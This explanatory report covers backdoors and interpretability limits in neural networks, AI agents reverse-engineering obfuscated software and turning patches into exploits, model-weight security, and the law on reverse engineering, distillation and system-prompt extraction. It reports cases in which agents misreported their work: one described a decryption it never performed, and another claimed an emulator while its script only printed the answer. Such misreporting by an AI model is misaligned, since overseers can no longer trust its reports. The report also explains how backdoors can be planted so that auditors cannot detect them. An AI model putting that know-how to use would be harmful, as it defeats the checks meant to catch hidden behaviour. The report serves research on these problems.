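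The guarantee is only that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. One version of late_fee could multiply the days by ten, and another of the same size could add the number to itself repeatedly. After obfuscation nobody could tell which version the library had written, but anyone could still find out that it charges 10 pence a day. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that replaces each program with the alphabetically first one of the same size that does the same job. It would take far too long to run, but it would meet the definition, because all equivalent programs of the same size would turn into the same text. That text might be quite readable. MIPS also converts weights to a standard form, to make them easier to understand.

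Indistinguishability obfuscation, combined with other cryptographic tools, can hide particular secrets, including back doors. If the four assumptions are true, greater intelligence won't help an analyst find those secrets, because the guarantee covers every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of. But no one has proved the assumptions, and a sufficiently powerful AI might be the first to refute one.

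### Back doors in the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a back door, then secretly sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The researchers prove two results about whether the bank could detect the back door.

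The company can alter any model by adding a part that reads certain details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a digital signature. The model changes its decision if the signature is valid, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. A bank that can only send applications to the model can't feasibly find one on which the altered model and the original disagree. This guarantee doesn't cover a bank that has the weights, because it might find the part that checks signatures.

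The other result does cover the weights, but only for two simple designs: random Fourier features and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The company follows the normal training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

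*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in the Fourier version of the back door. People without the key can find changes to the input that work even better than those the key provides, so the back door gives the company no special power.

Their own back door works in deep networks and instead lets the trainer make a large change to any input while the output stays almost the same. Suppose a network's first layer combines three whole-number inputs into one number, using the weights 0.31, 0.52 and −0.83. The weights add up to zero, so adding 1 to all three inputs doesn't change the number passed to the later layers. This is easy to spot with three weights, but with thousands of inputs and many outputs, finding a change that nearly cancels out everywhere is a very hard problem. A trainer can avoid that problem by choosing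 the change first, then generating random-looking weights to suit it.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that even an analyst with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the trainer had planted such a change. Honestly trained networks of this type contain similar changes by chance, so in this case the weights contain almost no information about whether the trainer planted one.

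The weights determine which changes cancel out. An analyst with unlimited time could find those changes by trying every possibility, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient analyst can. This is a counterexample to the third premise, and it applies whether or not the network has been tampered with.

The theorem covers networks that take whole numbers as inputs, have a first layer of fixed random weights, and have later layers that never stretch or shrink distances too much. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to language models. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant back doors in some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

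### What ordinary training can hide

A trainer who writes a secret directly into the weights has an advantage that ordinary training doesn't provide. Most attackers in the research on language models instead add training examples that pair text containing a trigger with a harmful reply, so the model has to learn to recognise the trigger.

Kaneko proved that if an attacker can train a model to follow a rule using a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and get a working detector. A rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attackers and defenders both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically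 hard problem.

The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, which are hard to get if the trigger is rare. The defender also ends up with another neural network, which recognises triggers without explaining anything. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. Still, it suggests that a model that learned everything from examples probably doesn't contain cryptographically protected secrets.

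A defender may not need to find a back door's trigger in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed a game in which the defender has the full model and must say whether a given input sets off a back door. The attacker has to make the back door work for a trigger chosen at random. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be efficiently learned from examples. For decision trees of manageable size with evenly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But under assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defence always works for general programs of manageable size.

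Defenders can sometimes remove a back door without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an untrusted program for modular addition. Suppose the program adds modulo 113 and answers a random 15% of questions wrongly. To add 40 and 50, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 40 + 20 and 50 − 20. The user then asks for the sum of the two answers, 60 + 30, and gets 90 without ever asking for 40 + 50. Each attempt relies on three answers, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. After many attempts with different random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

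Similar methods provably work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes small decision trees. The methods need only black-box access, but they rely on the task's mathematical structure. For example, there is no known way to split a request for a letter of complaint into random requests and add up the replies.

### Functions with no short description

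Even an analyst who could extract everything from a system might not be able to describe it briefly. Consider rules that take ten yes-or-no answers and return yes or no. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers, and a rule can return either result for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one rule in about 17 million can have a description that short. Every other rule takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, which is barely shorter than the full table of its 1,024 results.

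Trained networks differ from random rules because they learned from text with a great deal of regularity. Some of the tasks they learned have very short descriptions, like the three-line program for counting letters that researchers recovered from a transformer. But a language model also stores thousands of birthdays that no formula produces, so a complete description of the model would have to list them.

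Sun and Toneva note that an analyst looking for the circuit behind next-word prediction may find that the whole model matters, so they looked for parts of the task that resemble something simpler. In GPT-2, they compared word prediction with identifying parts of speech, using the similarity measure from their other tests. The score across all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mainly on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. This is far from an explanation of either task, but it suggests that some parts of a large model may be much easier to describe than others.

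The description may not need to be short enough for a person to read. Tegmark and Omohundro propose having software check the extracted program, so it could be millions of lines long. People would have to understand only the requirements it meets.

### Checking the answer

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs for a large library of mathematics is only about 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI could therefore write the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it.

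A powerful AI can prove that another AI is safe only if a proof of reasonable length exists. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. But the only proof might be a list of every case, and a list of 10⁴⁵ prompts is too long to use. In that case, checking that an extracted program matches a network on every input can be as hard as finding the program, and passed tests may be the best evidence available.

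Their proposal partly avoids this problem because people would use the extracted program instead of the network. The program would then only have to meet its requirements, even if it differed from the network in places. The proof for the binary addition program that MIPS recovered showed that the program met its requirements. Such a proof can give people a safe replacement, but it can't show that the original network was safe.

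Someone also has to state the requirements precisely. "No access without a valid password" is fairly easy to formalise. Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a much harder one. Sun and Toneva write that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation of how a network works, so it isn't clear what a proof of one would have to establish.

### Every possible system and the usual ones

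| Premise | For every possible system | For typical trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights determine what the system computes | True, if they include every connected part and the input is complete | True, but tools and memory supply much of the input |
| They contain all the information needed | True for behaviour, false for intent and history | The same |
| A capable enough analyst can extract it | False, under standard cryptographic assumptions | Unknown; true for some very small networks |
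| The result is brief enough to be useful | False | Plausible for particular skills, unlikely for everything a model knows |
| Someone can check it | False for claims about every input | Often true for narrow claims, especially about small networks |

The unknown entry in the table is the most important one, and no theorem settles it. The hardness results cover systems designed to be difficult to read, or the worst case among all networks. A developer who trains a model to be useful has no reason to make it unreadable, and Kaneko's result suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to make it unreadable by accident. A sufficiently powerful AI could therefore plausibly explain most of what an ordinary model does.

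A sufficiently powerful AI would be much less reliable if asked to guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour. People ask for that guarantee when they suspect the trainer of hiding something, and such a trainer might have deliberately chosen one of the difficult cases.

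## What the owners of AI systems can still keep secret

AI developers have secrets that competitors and attackers want, such as their product code, model weights and training methods. How well they can keep a secret depends mostly on where it is stored. Customers can inspect anything on their own machines, and AI has made this much easier. Outsiders can't inspect weights that stay on the developer's servers unless they steal them.

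### Software on the customer's machine

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 came with a source map, a file that links the compressed code in a product to the text its programmers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code were exposed. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had copied the whole codebase to several places on GitHub within hours.

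Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and tried to have the copies removed. heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic made 8,100 takedown requests but soon narrowed them to just under a hundred. Programmers rebuilt the design in Python with help from OpenAI's Codex. They say their version, Claw-Code, contains none of Anthropic's files.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leaked code contained further evidence of an unreleased model internally called Capybara. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

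Even without these mistakes, Anthropic could not have kept the program's logic secret for long. In July, Antonio Bustamante had Kimi K3 analyse a later version of Claude Code that had no packaging error, and he published the results in an article written by Kimi K3, *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026). The work took about an hour on one laptop. Most of the 236-megabyte file was the application, whose JavaScript was still stored as text with shortened names. Ghidra took 47 minutes to analyse the rest and found 72,108 functions, but these belonged to a general-purpose program for running JavaScript and revealed nothing about how Claude Code works.

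Kimi K3 found 1,282 kinds of event that the program can report to its developer, 287 places where the program checks whether a feature is switched on, several versions of the system prompt, and a complete sign-in server for companies. It also reported two medium-severity and four low-severity weaknesses, along with a longer list of parts it had checked and found sound. Kimi K3 rated the severity itself and did not test one of the six weaknesses, so they are best treated as leads. The analysis suggests that the March leak mainly revealed names, comments and file layout, since much of the logic was readable without it.

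A company can train its own model to refuse to reverse engineer its products, but it can't control whether someone else's open-weight model will refuse. Bustamante chose Kimi K3 after hearing that it was far less restrictive than Anthropic's Fable. GPT-6 Astra also refused many tasks in SRE-Bench.

### How much obfuscation helps

A developer who has to ship a program can obfuscate it. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator protects every program, but commercial tools are designed only to make analysis take more effort than the secret is worth. In 2026, three security teams published tests of how well obfuscation works against AI agents.

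In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested AI agents on 24 small programs from hacking competitions held in 2025, 20 of them with some protection. Each agent had up to three attempts to find a secret string or an input that the program would accept. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 79% of the programs, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 63%, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 58%. In total, 88% of the programs were solved by at least one agent.

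Most protections only slowed the agents down. For example, hiding code until the program runs made sessions longer, but the agents usually found a way to see the code. False clues led several runs to a wrong answer, yet at least one agent solved each of the three programs that used them. Taking away the agents' decompiler made no difference on 20 of the 24 programs, so defences that only confuse decompilers probably achieve little.

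Every agent failed to solve the same three programs. One made debugging so difficult that no agent managed it, and no human team had solved that program in the competition either. Another used an altered version of a public program. Some human teams had solved it by consulting the public source code, but the agents worked from the binary alone and relied on how the standard version behaves.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* adds prices. In April 2026, Elastic's researchers took one short password-checking program and protected it in different ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the password by reading the program, without running it. Two of the 22 runs hung, and the other 20 went as follows:

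| Protection | Solved | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One method | 4 of 6 | $0.47–6.00 |
| Two methods | 3 of 6 | $1.08–3.85 |
| Heaviest combinations | 0 of 7 | – |

The researchers then chose the most aggressive settings for six of the protected versions that Opus 4.6 had solved. The model solved all six again, but in the worst case the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35.

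Another copy of Opus 4.6 supervised the runs and stopped those that seemed stuck. The failures therefore show the model's limits on a budget of a few dollars, and Elastic thinks the model might have solved more with a larger budget and some guidance. A few dollars is a realistic limit for a company that analyses thousands of files, but a competitor interested in a single product could spend far more.

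Protection also took little time to make. In a one-week project, Elastic's researchers had Opus 4.6 write new defences against itself. One of the programs runs in about 55 milliseconds, but Opus 4.6 worked on it for 56 minutes, at a cost of nearly $10, without finding the password.

Quarkslab, another security company, let its agents run code as well as read it. It gave Claude Code 80 minutes to recover hidden strings from protected programs, mostly with Opus 4.6 and in later sessions with Opus 5. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average. The agents ran the parts of the protected code they needed and collected the results without ever untangling the code, and those results are often all an attacker wants.

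Quarkslab gives no success rate or cost, and some of the apparent successes were not real. One agent found a file containing the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. Another said it had written an emulator for the program, but its script only printed the right answer. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation is a "cost multiplier" and not security.

Newer models may have reduced that multiplier. In SRE-Bench, where agents could also run the programs, protection nearly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score but barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's. A developer can't improve the protection on copies that customers already have, and anyone who keeps a copy can try again with a newer model. Obfuscation is therefore better suited to secrets that soon lose their value, such as the plot of an unreleased game, than to an algorithm that a company hopes to keep secret for ten years.

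### The race after a patch

Developers can also reveal a security flaw by fixing it. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and the differences point to the flaw. Suppose a library's software has thousands of functions and an update changes only the comparison with 30 in late_fee. An attacker who compares the two versions knows where to look, and every library that hasn't installed the update is exposed.

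Turning a patch into an attack used to take skilled people weeks. In 2017, for example, the WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had produced its first "proof-of-concept exploit" for a Windows flaw in 31 minutes. The result came from an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). That exploit could crash the computer on demand, which proves that the model had found the flaw, but it could not take control of the computer.

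Xiao and colleagues later gave Mythos Preview the compiled programs from before and after the patches for 21 recent Windows flaws, but no source code. Within six hours, it had crashed the system with 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200. It then gained full control of the machine with eight of them, at a total cost of $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system with 15 and never gained full control.

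Companies install patches more slowly than that. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's managed update service, which is probably relatively fast, as a reference. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

With open-source software, attackers can start writing an exploit before the update is available. Mozilla puts fixes for its Firefox browser in a public code repository, and the 18 patches in the study reached users a median of 19 days later. Mythos Preview turned eight of these patches into working exploits, the first in just under an hour.

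The model did not carry out complete attacks. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine by itself, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run a program on the machine. An attacker would also have to find victims, get the exploit onto their computers and avoid detection. But Xiao and colleagues argue that writing the exploit used to be the slowest step, because few people had the skills.

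Like other software, AI apps and agents need security updates. Their makers can keep a flaw secret until they publish the fix. After that, customers are safe only if they install the fix before someone else works out the flaw from it.

### Checking malware and suppliers' software

Defenders use the same skills. Agents can work out what new malware does, and SRE-Bench and Intezer's reconstruction of TinyTurla-NG show their progress. But malware authors can use obfuscation too. Elastic's automated pipelines analyse large numbers of files, so the company wants each analysis to be fast and cheap. Elastic concludes that heavy obfuscation still works against such pipelines, even where an analyst with more time and a bigger budget might succeed.

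Customers can also check whether a supplier's program does anything the supplier hasn't mentioned. Bustamante's project did some of this for Claude Code, for example by listing what the program can report to Anthropic.

An agent's report that a program contains nothing hidden is weak evidence, however. Elastic's researchers hid a second program inside a modified copy of a public encryption library. When they asked Opus 4.6 to analyse the result without any warning, it described an ordinary encryption tool and looked no further. When they told it that something was hidden, it noticed only an oddity and dismissed it. That attempt took 12 minutes and cost $5.20. The researchers believe a skilled person would have found the hidden code in under five minutes. But they had designed it specifically to fool this model, which had found the hidden program in all the earlier versions.

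Agents can also raise false alarms. Quarkslab's agents repeatedly mistook a harmless program's protection for spyware. Customers' agents may therefore report a supplier's obfuscated product as malware.

Developers can check their own code more reliably because they have the source and can test each finding. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That figure doesn't include false alarms. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticised Anthropic for not publishing how often the model flags code that has no flaws.

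### Models on phones

An app that runs a model on the phone itself works without a connection, and the user's data can stay private. But the weights are then stored on the user's phone, and someone may be able to copy them without understanding the model.

In an early survey, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from the US and China and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. In 41% of these, the developers had left the model as an ordinary unencrypted file. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, using deliberately simple methods. An app has to decrypt a model before using it, which leaves an unprotected copy in the phone's memory. Because many developers buy the same models from specialist companies, just 18 of the extracted models affected 347 apps.

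*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes two later studies. In one, researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In the other, an automatic tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. The review also reports that more advanced extraction methods often fail on real apps, even when they work in the laboratory. A second review, also called *SoK* but about AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that custom encryption and unusual file formats still make copying difficult, though it calls the existing defences partial.

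A stronger defence is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the phone's operating system can't read. This matters because, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) points out, the phone's owner may have tampered with the operating system. But these environments have little memory and are too slow to run a whole language model efficiently.

Some designs therefore do only the light computation inside the protected area and send the heavy multiplication to the phone's ordinary graphics processor, with the weights disguised. For example, if a weight is 3 and the input is 5, the protected area doubles the weight and sends out 6, so the graphics processor never receives the 3. The graphics processor multiplies 6 by 5 and returns 30, which the protected area halves to get 15.

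Undoing the disguise has to take little computation, which limits how well it can hide the weights. Adding a different random number to every weight would hide them well, but removing the effect of those numbers from the results would take as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use simpler changes, which leave patterns. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several published schemes share a weakness, and that copies built despite the disguise performed about as well as the protected models.

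The researchers tested four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and assumed the owner had adapted a public model that the attacker could also download. They also proposed a better disguise, which made the attacker's copies only as good, on average, as those possible with black-box access. But they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it would resist a new one.

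The weights of openly released models such as Kimi K3 are no longer secret. Once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it has no value, according to RAND's report on securing model weights (2024).

### Weights on the developer's servers

Distillation copies only behaviour, so the threat to the weights themselves comes from hackers, spies and dishonest employees.

RAND, an American research organisation, concentrated on weights because they combine the results of costly data, computing and research in a single file. It also considers them easier to guard than a model's architecture. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 18 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Few employees need to read the weights, so a company can give the others interfaces that let them use the model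 without copying it. Far more employees need to know the main points of the architecture, which an engineer can remember without copying any files.

RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, as permanently leaked, citing news stories about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its main framework, which defines five security levels. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report covers 38 methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Level 5 is for defending against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that this level has to cover computer security, buildings, staff and suppliers, and is hard to achieve while staying productive. SecurityWeek reported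 that RAND doubted whether current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

Confidential computing protects weights while a computer is using them. Like a phone's trusted execution environment, it prevents other software on the server from reading the data. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors support it, so a data centre doesn't have to send disguised weights to an unprotected chip. Zhou and colleagues excluded such processors from their study. Confidential computing doesn't stop an employee with permission to export the weights from selling them.

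RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design for running models. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematically verified rules for how the parts communicate. RAND says companies could build such a centre with existing technology. But the limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make it impractical for most uses, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

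Training methods are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable idea may be in code, documents, messages and people's memories at once, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal it. They list 44 methods of attack and define another set of five security levels. They mainly advise dividing up knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this could take years to prepare and require government help.

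AI companies have also made public commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, tie safety requirements to what a model can do. Such commitments alone don't show which attackers a company could stop today. RAND argues that these documents are effective only if outsiders also understand how a company's measures translate into actual security.

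Nolan reports that in March 2026, in the days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. No weights leaked in either case, and a company would normally guard them much more closely than a blog post. But both leaks were caused by ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

### Secrets that owners can afford to lose

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. The same principle is useful for AI products, because customers and competitors can now cheaply find out how most shipped software works.

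Much of Claude Code seems to stay secure even when others can read its code, because the code doesn't reveal anyone's keys. Kimi K3 could read how the sign-in server handles passwords and permissions, and found most of it sound. A warning that depends on a fixed list of dangerous commands is easier to evade, because anyone who reads the list can look for commands that aren't on it. Xiao and colleagues recommend removing whole classes of flaw by design, such as by using programming languages that prevent common memory errors. That leaves fewer flaws to fix, so attackers learn less from patches.

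Obscurity still offers some protection. Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in April 2026 that Mythos was probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the programs in medical devices and factories. But they warned that an attacker who knows such a field well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Medical devices and factory systems are also among the hardest to update, so attackers can still exploit a flaw long after someone finds it.

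Weights fail Kerckhoffs's test because the theft of a copy is itself the harm to the owner. The owner also can't replace them in minutes, which is the main advantage of a key. Stolen weights keep working, and the thief can run them without the owner's filters or monitoring. Training a replacement is expensive and would not disable the stolen model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

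Strict secrecy also slows down the people who build the models, so a company can't apply it to everything. It makes most sense for weights, keys and a few training methods. A company that expects competitors to read its client program can keep its passwords, unreleased plans and most important safety checks out of it, and then it loses little if they do read it.

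## What the law says about reverse engineering an AI system

A company may be able to sue outsiders who take its software apart, even if it can't stop them from doing it. In the US and the EU, four bodies of law matter most. A trade-secret case depends mainly on how someone got the information, a copyright case on what they copied, an anti-circumvention case on whether they broke a digital lock, and a contract case on what they had promised. Legislators wrote most of these rules before chatbots existed, and courts have applied few of them to AI models.

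### The four sets of rules

In the US, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that a leading model's weights and training methods easily qualify. The owner can sue people who obtain a secret by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. But federal law expressly treats reverse engineering as proper, so anyone may buy a product, take it apart and use what they learn. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar rule, except for people who have a valid duty, such as a contractual one, not to reverse engineer the product.

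Copyright protects the text of a program, including its machine code, but not the ideas behind it. Whoever wrote late_fee can stop others from copying its code, but not from charging 10 pence a day. Decompiling raises a copyright problem because the analyst has to copy the program to study it. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), the games company Accolade had disassembled Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. A US appeals court held that this copying was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

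Article 6 of the EU's Software Directive allows decompilation to make an independently written program work with the original. The analyst must have a right to use the original, may decompile only the parts needed, and can't use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in expression.

Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. Variant's *License to Distill* argues that in the US it probably doesn't, because a training process produces the weights, not a person. Variant is an investment firm that wants start-ups to be able to distil leading models, so it has a stake in the answer.

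Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. One exception lets lawful users of a program bypass such a measure to make another program work with it. Another allows good-faith security testing if the owner or operator of the computer agrees. The section covers only copyrighted works, so it may not protect encrypted weights, which might not qualify for copyright.

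Contracts can take away much of this freedom. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its services or using them to train competing models. Variant notes that US courts could refuse to enforce a ban on reverse engineering, but that most have not. In the EU, a contract can't forbid the decompilation that Article 6 allows.

### Taking a client program apart

The law is clearest for programs on the user's own machine. In the United States, someone who decompiles a chatbot app to connect another program to it can rely on Sega v. Accolade and the interoperability exception in section 1201, but may still breach the app's terms. In Europe, that person would have a defence against both copyright and contract claims.

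Neither rule permits publishing a near copy. Zorz reports that Intezer wanted its rebuilt programs to behave identically to the originals, and Intezer's version of the TinyTurla-NG backdoor also has almost the same structure as the original. Malware makers are unlikely to sue, but if someone sold an equally close copy of a commercial program, the vendor would have a much better case than Sega had against Accolade, which wrote its own games.

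AI could also weaken the vendor's trade secret protection. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), source code can remain a trade secret after the compiled program goes on sale, partly because it is so hard to recover from that program. But Kimi K3 needed only about an hour to read much of Claude Code's logic. If anyone can do that easily, a court might decide that such logic is readily ascertainable. Even a competitor who had bribed an employee for the logic could then argue that it was not a trade secret.

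### Studying published weights

Researchers who download an open-weight model and look for circuits in it take the least legal risk. For example, Moonshot gave up any trade secrecy in Kimi K3's weights by publishing them, and researchers can read them without bypassing any access controls. Even if copyright protects the weights, it doesn't protect the algorithms that researchers find in them.

The licence is the main remaining limit. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, barred people from using the model to improve other language models. Leaked weights are riskier, because someone who acquires a trade secret and has reason to know it was stolen can also be liable.

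### Distilling a hosted model

Beck Reed Riden found no published decision directly about distillation. Copyright gives the model's owner little protection. The US Copyright Office doesn't treat text generated entirely by AI as copyrightable, and Anthropic's terms assign any rights in Claude's output to the user. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported.

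Trade-secret law is less clear. A customer who pays for access and studies the answers looks much like someone who buys a product and takes it apart, which the law generally allows. But in Compulife v. Newman (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The court reasoned that although anyone could look up a single quote, no human could have collected so many.

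The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was on a similar scale. But Compulife's quotes came straight from a secret database, so the bot was copying the secret piece by piece, whereas a distiller collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model with different weights. Variant points out that no court has yet accepted outputs as a proxy for the secrets behind them.

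Contract claims avoid that problem but have other limits. Anthropic can enforce its terms only against people who agreed to them, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may not have. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is really about copying. Anthropic made this argument when Reddit sued it for collecting posts without permission. In March 2026 a federal court rejected the argument, at least as a reason to keep the case out of state court. That ruling would help Anthropic in a suit against a distiller, but Anthropic would have to argue against its earlier position.

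Fake accounts give Anthropic a stronger case. Some courts applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, have accepted that a banned user who returns under another name has no authorisation. The system's owner must also show a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about what counts as a loss. Variant concludes that the outcome will depend much more on how a distiller got the outputs than on what it did with them. A customer who uses a valid account has a reasonable defence, unlike a company that uses thousands of false ones. But if that company is in China, Anthropic could win in an American court and still have no way to collect damages.

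American companies distil each other's models too. Elon Musk admitted in court, during his case against OpenAI's Sam Altman, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. A suit between two American companies would be more likely to produce an enforceable ruling.

Beck Reed Riden also raises a question about people who had no part in the copying. Suppose a start-up builds its product on an open-weight model, and it later emerges that the model's developer had distilled Claude. Trade-secret law can apply to people who had reason to know that someone obtained a secret improperly. It is unclear how much a start-up would have to check before downloading a model that thousands of others already use.

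### Extracting a system prompt

In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued three competitors for allegedly getting its chatbot to reveal confidential information. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the claim against one of them, Doximity, is that someone posed as a medical professional and used a series of manipulative prompts to obtain the system prompt, which OpenEvidence calls its "crown jewels".

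The obvious objection is that a company can hardly call something secret if its own product reveals it to users. In its dispute with OpenEvidence, Pathway Medical argued that sending prompts through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. OpenEvidence's best reply probably concerns how the competitor got access. If a competitor lied about being a doctor to get an account, a court could find misrepresentation whether or not it considered the prompts lawful.

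The first two suits to end did not resolve the question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway after Doximity bought the company. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity. It then agreed to settle with the third competitor, Veracity Health. By November 2025, only the Doximity suit remained.

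### Can a model that knows the original write a clean copy?

Programmers have long used a method called a clean room to rewrite software without infringing copyright. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. If the two programs turn out alike, the second team can't have copied the original code.

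A dispute in March 2026 tested this idea. It concerned chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Mark Pilgrim released the library in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, used Claude Code to rewrite it and released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. In a comment quoted in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026), Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code.

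Pilgrim is right on that point. Blanchard had worked on the library for over a decade and acknowledges that Claude already knew it too. Claude also consulted parts of the old code during the project, and Blanchard published transcripts showing where.

But the law doesn't require a clean room, which is only a way to prove that nobody copied. To show infringement, Pilgrim would need to find protected text or structure from the old version in the new one. Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector, which found an average similarity of 0.04%, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he knew of nobody who had identified any surviving copyrighted material. *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) noted that nobody had taken legal action by 13 March.

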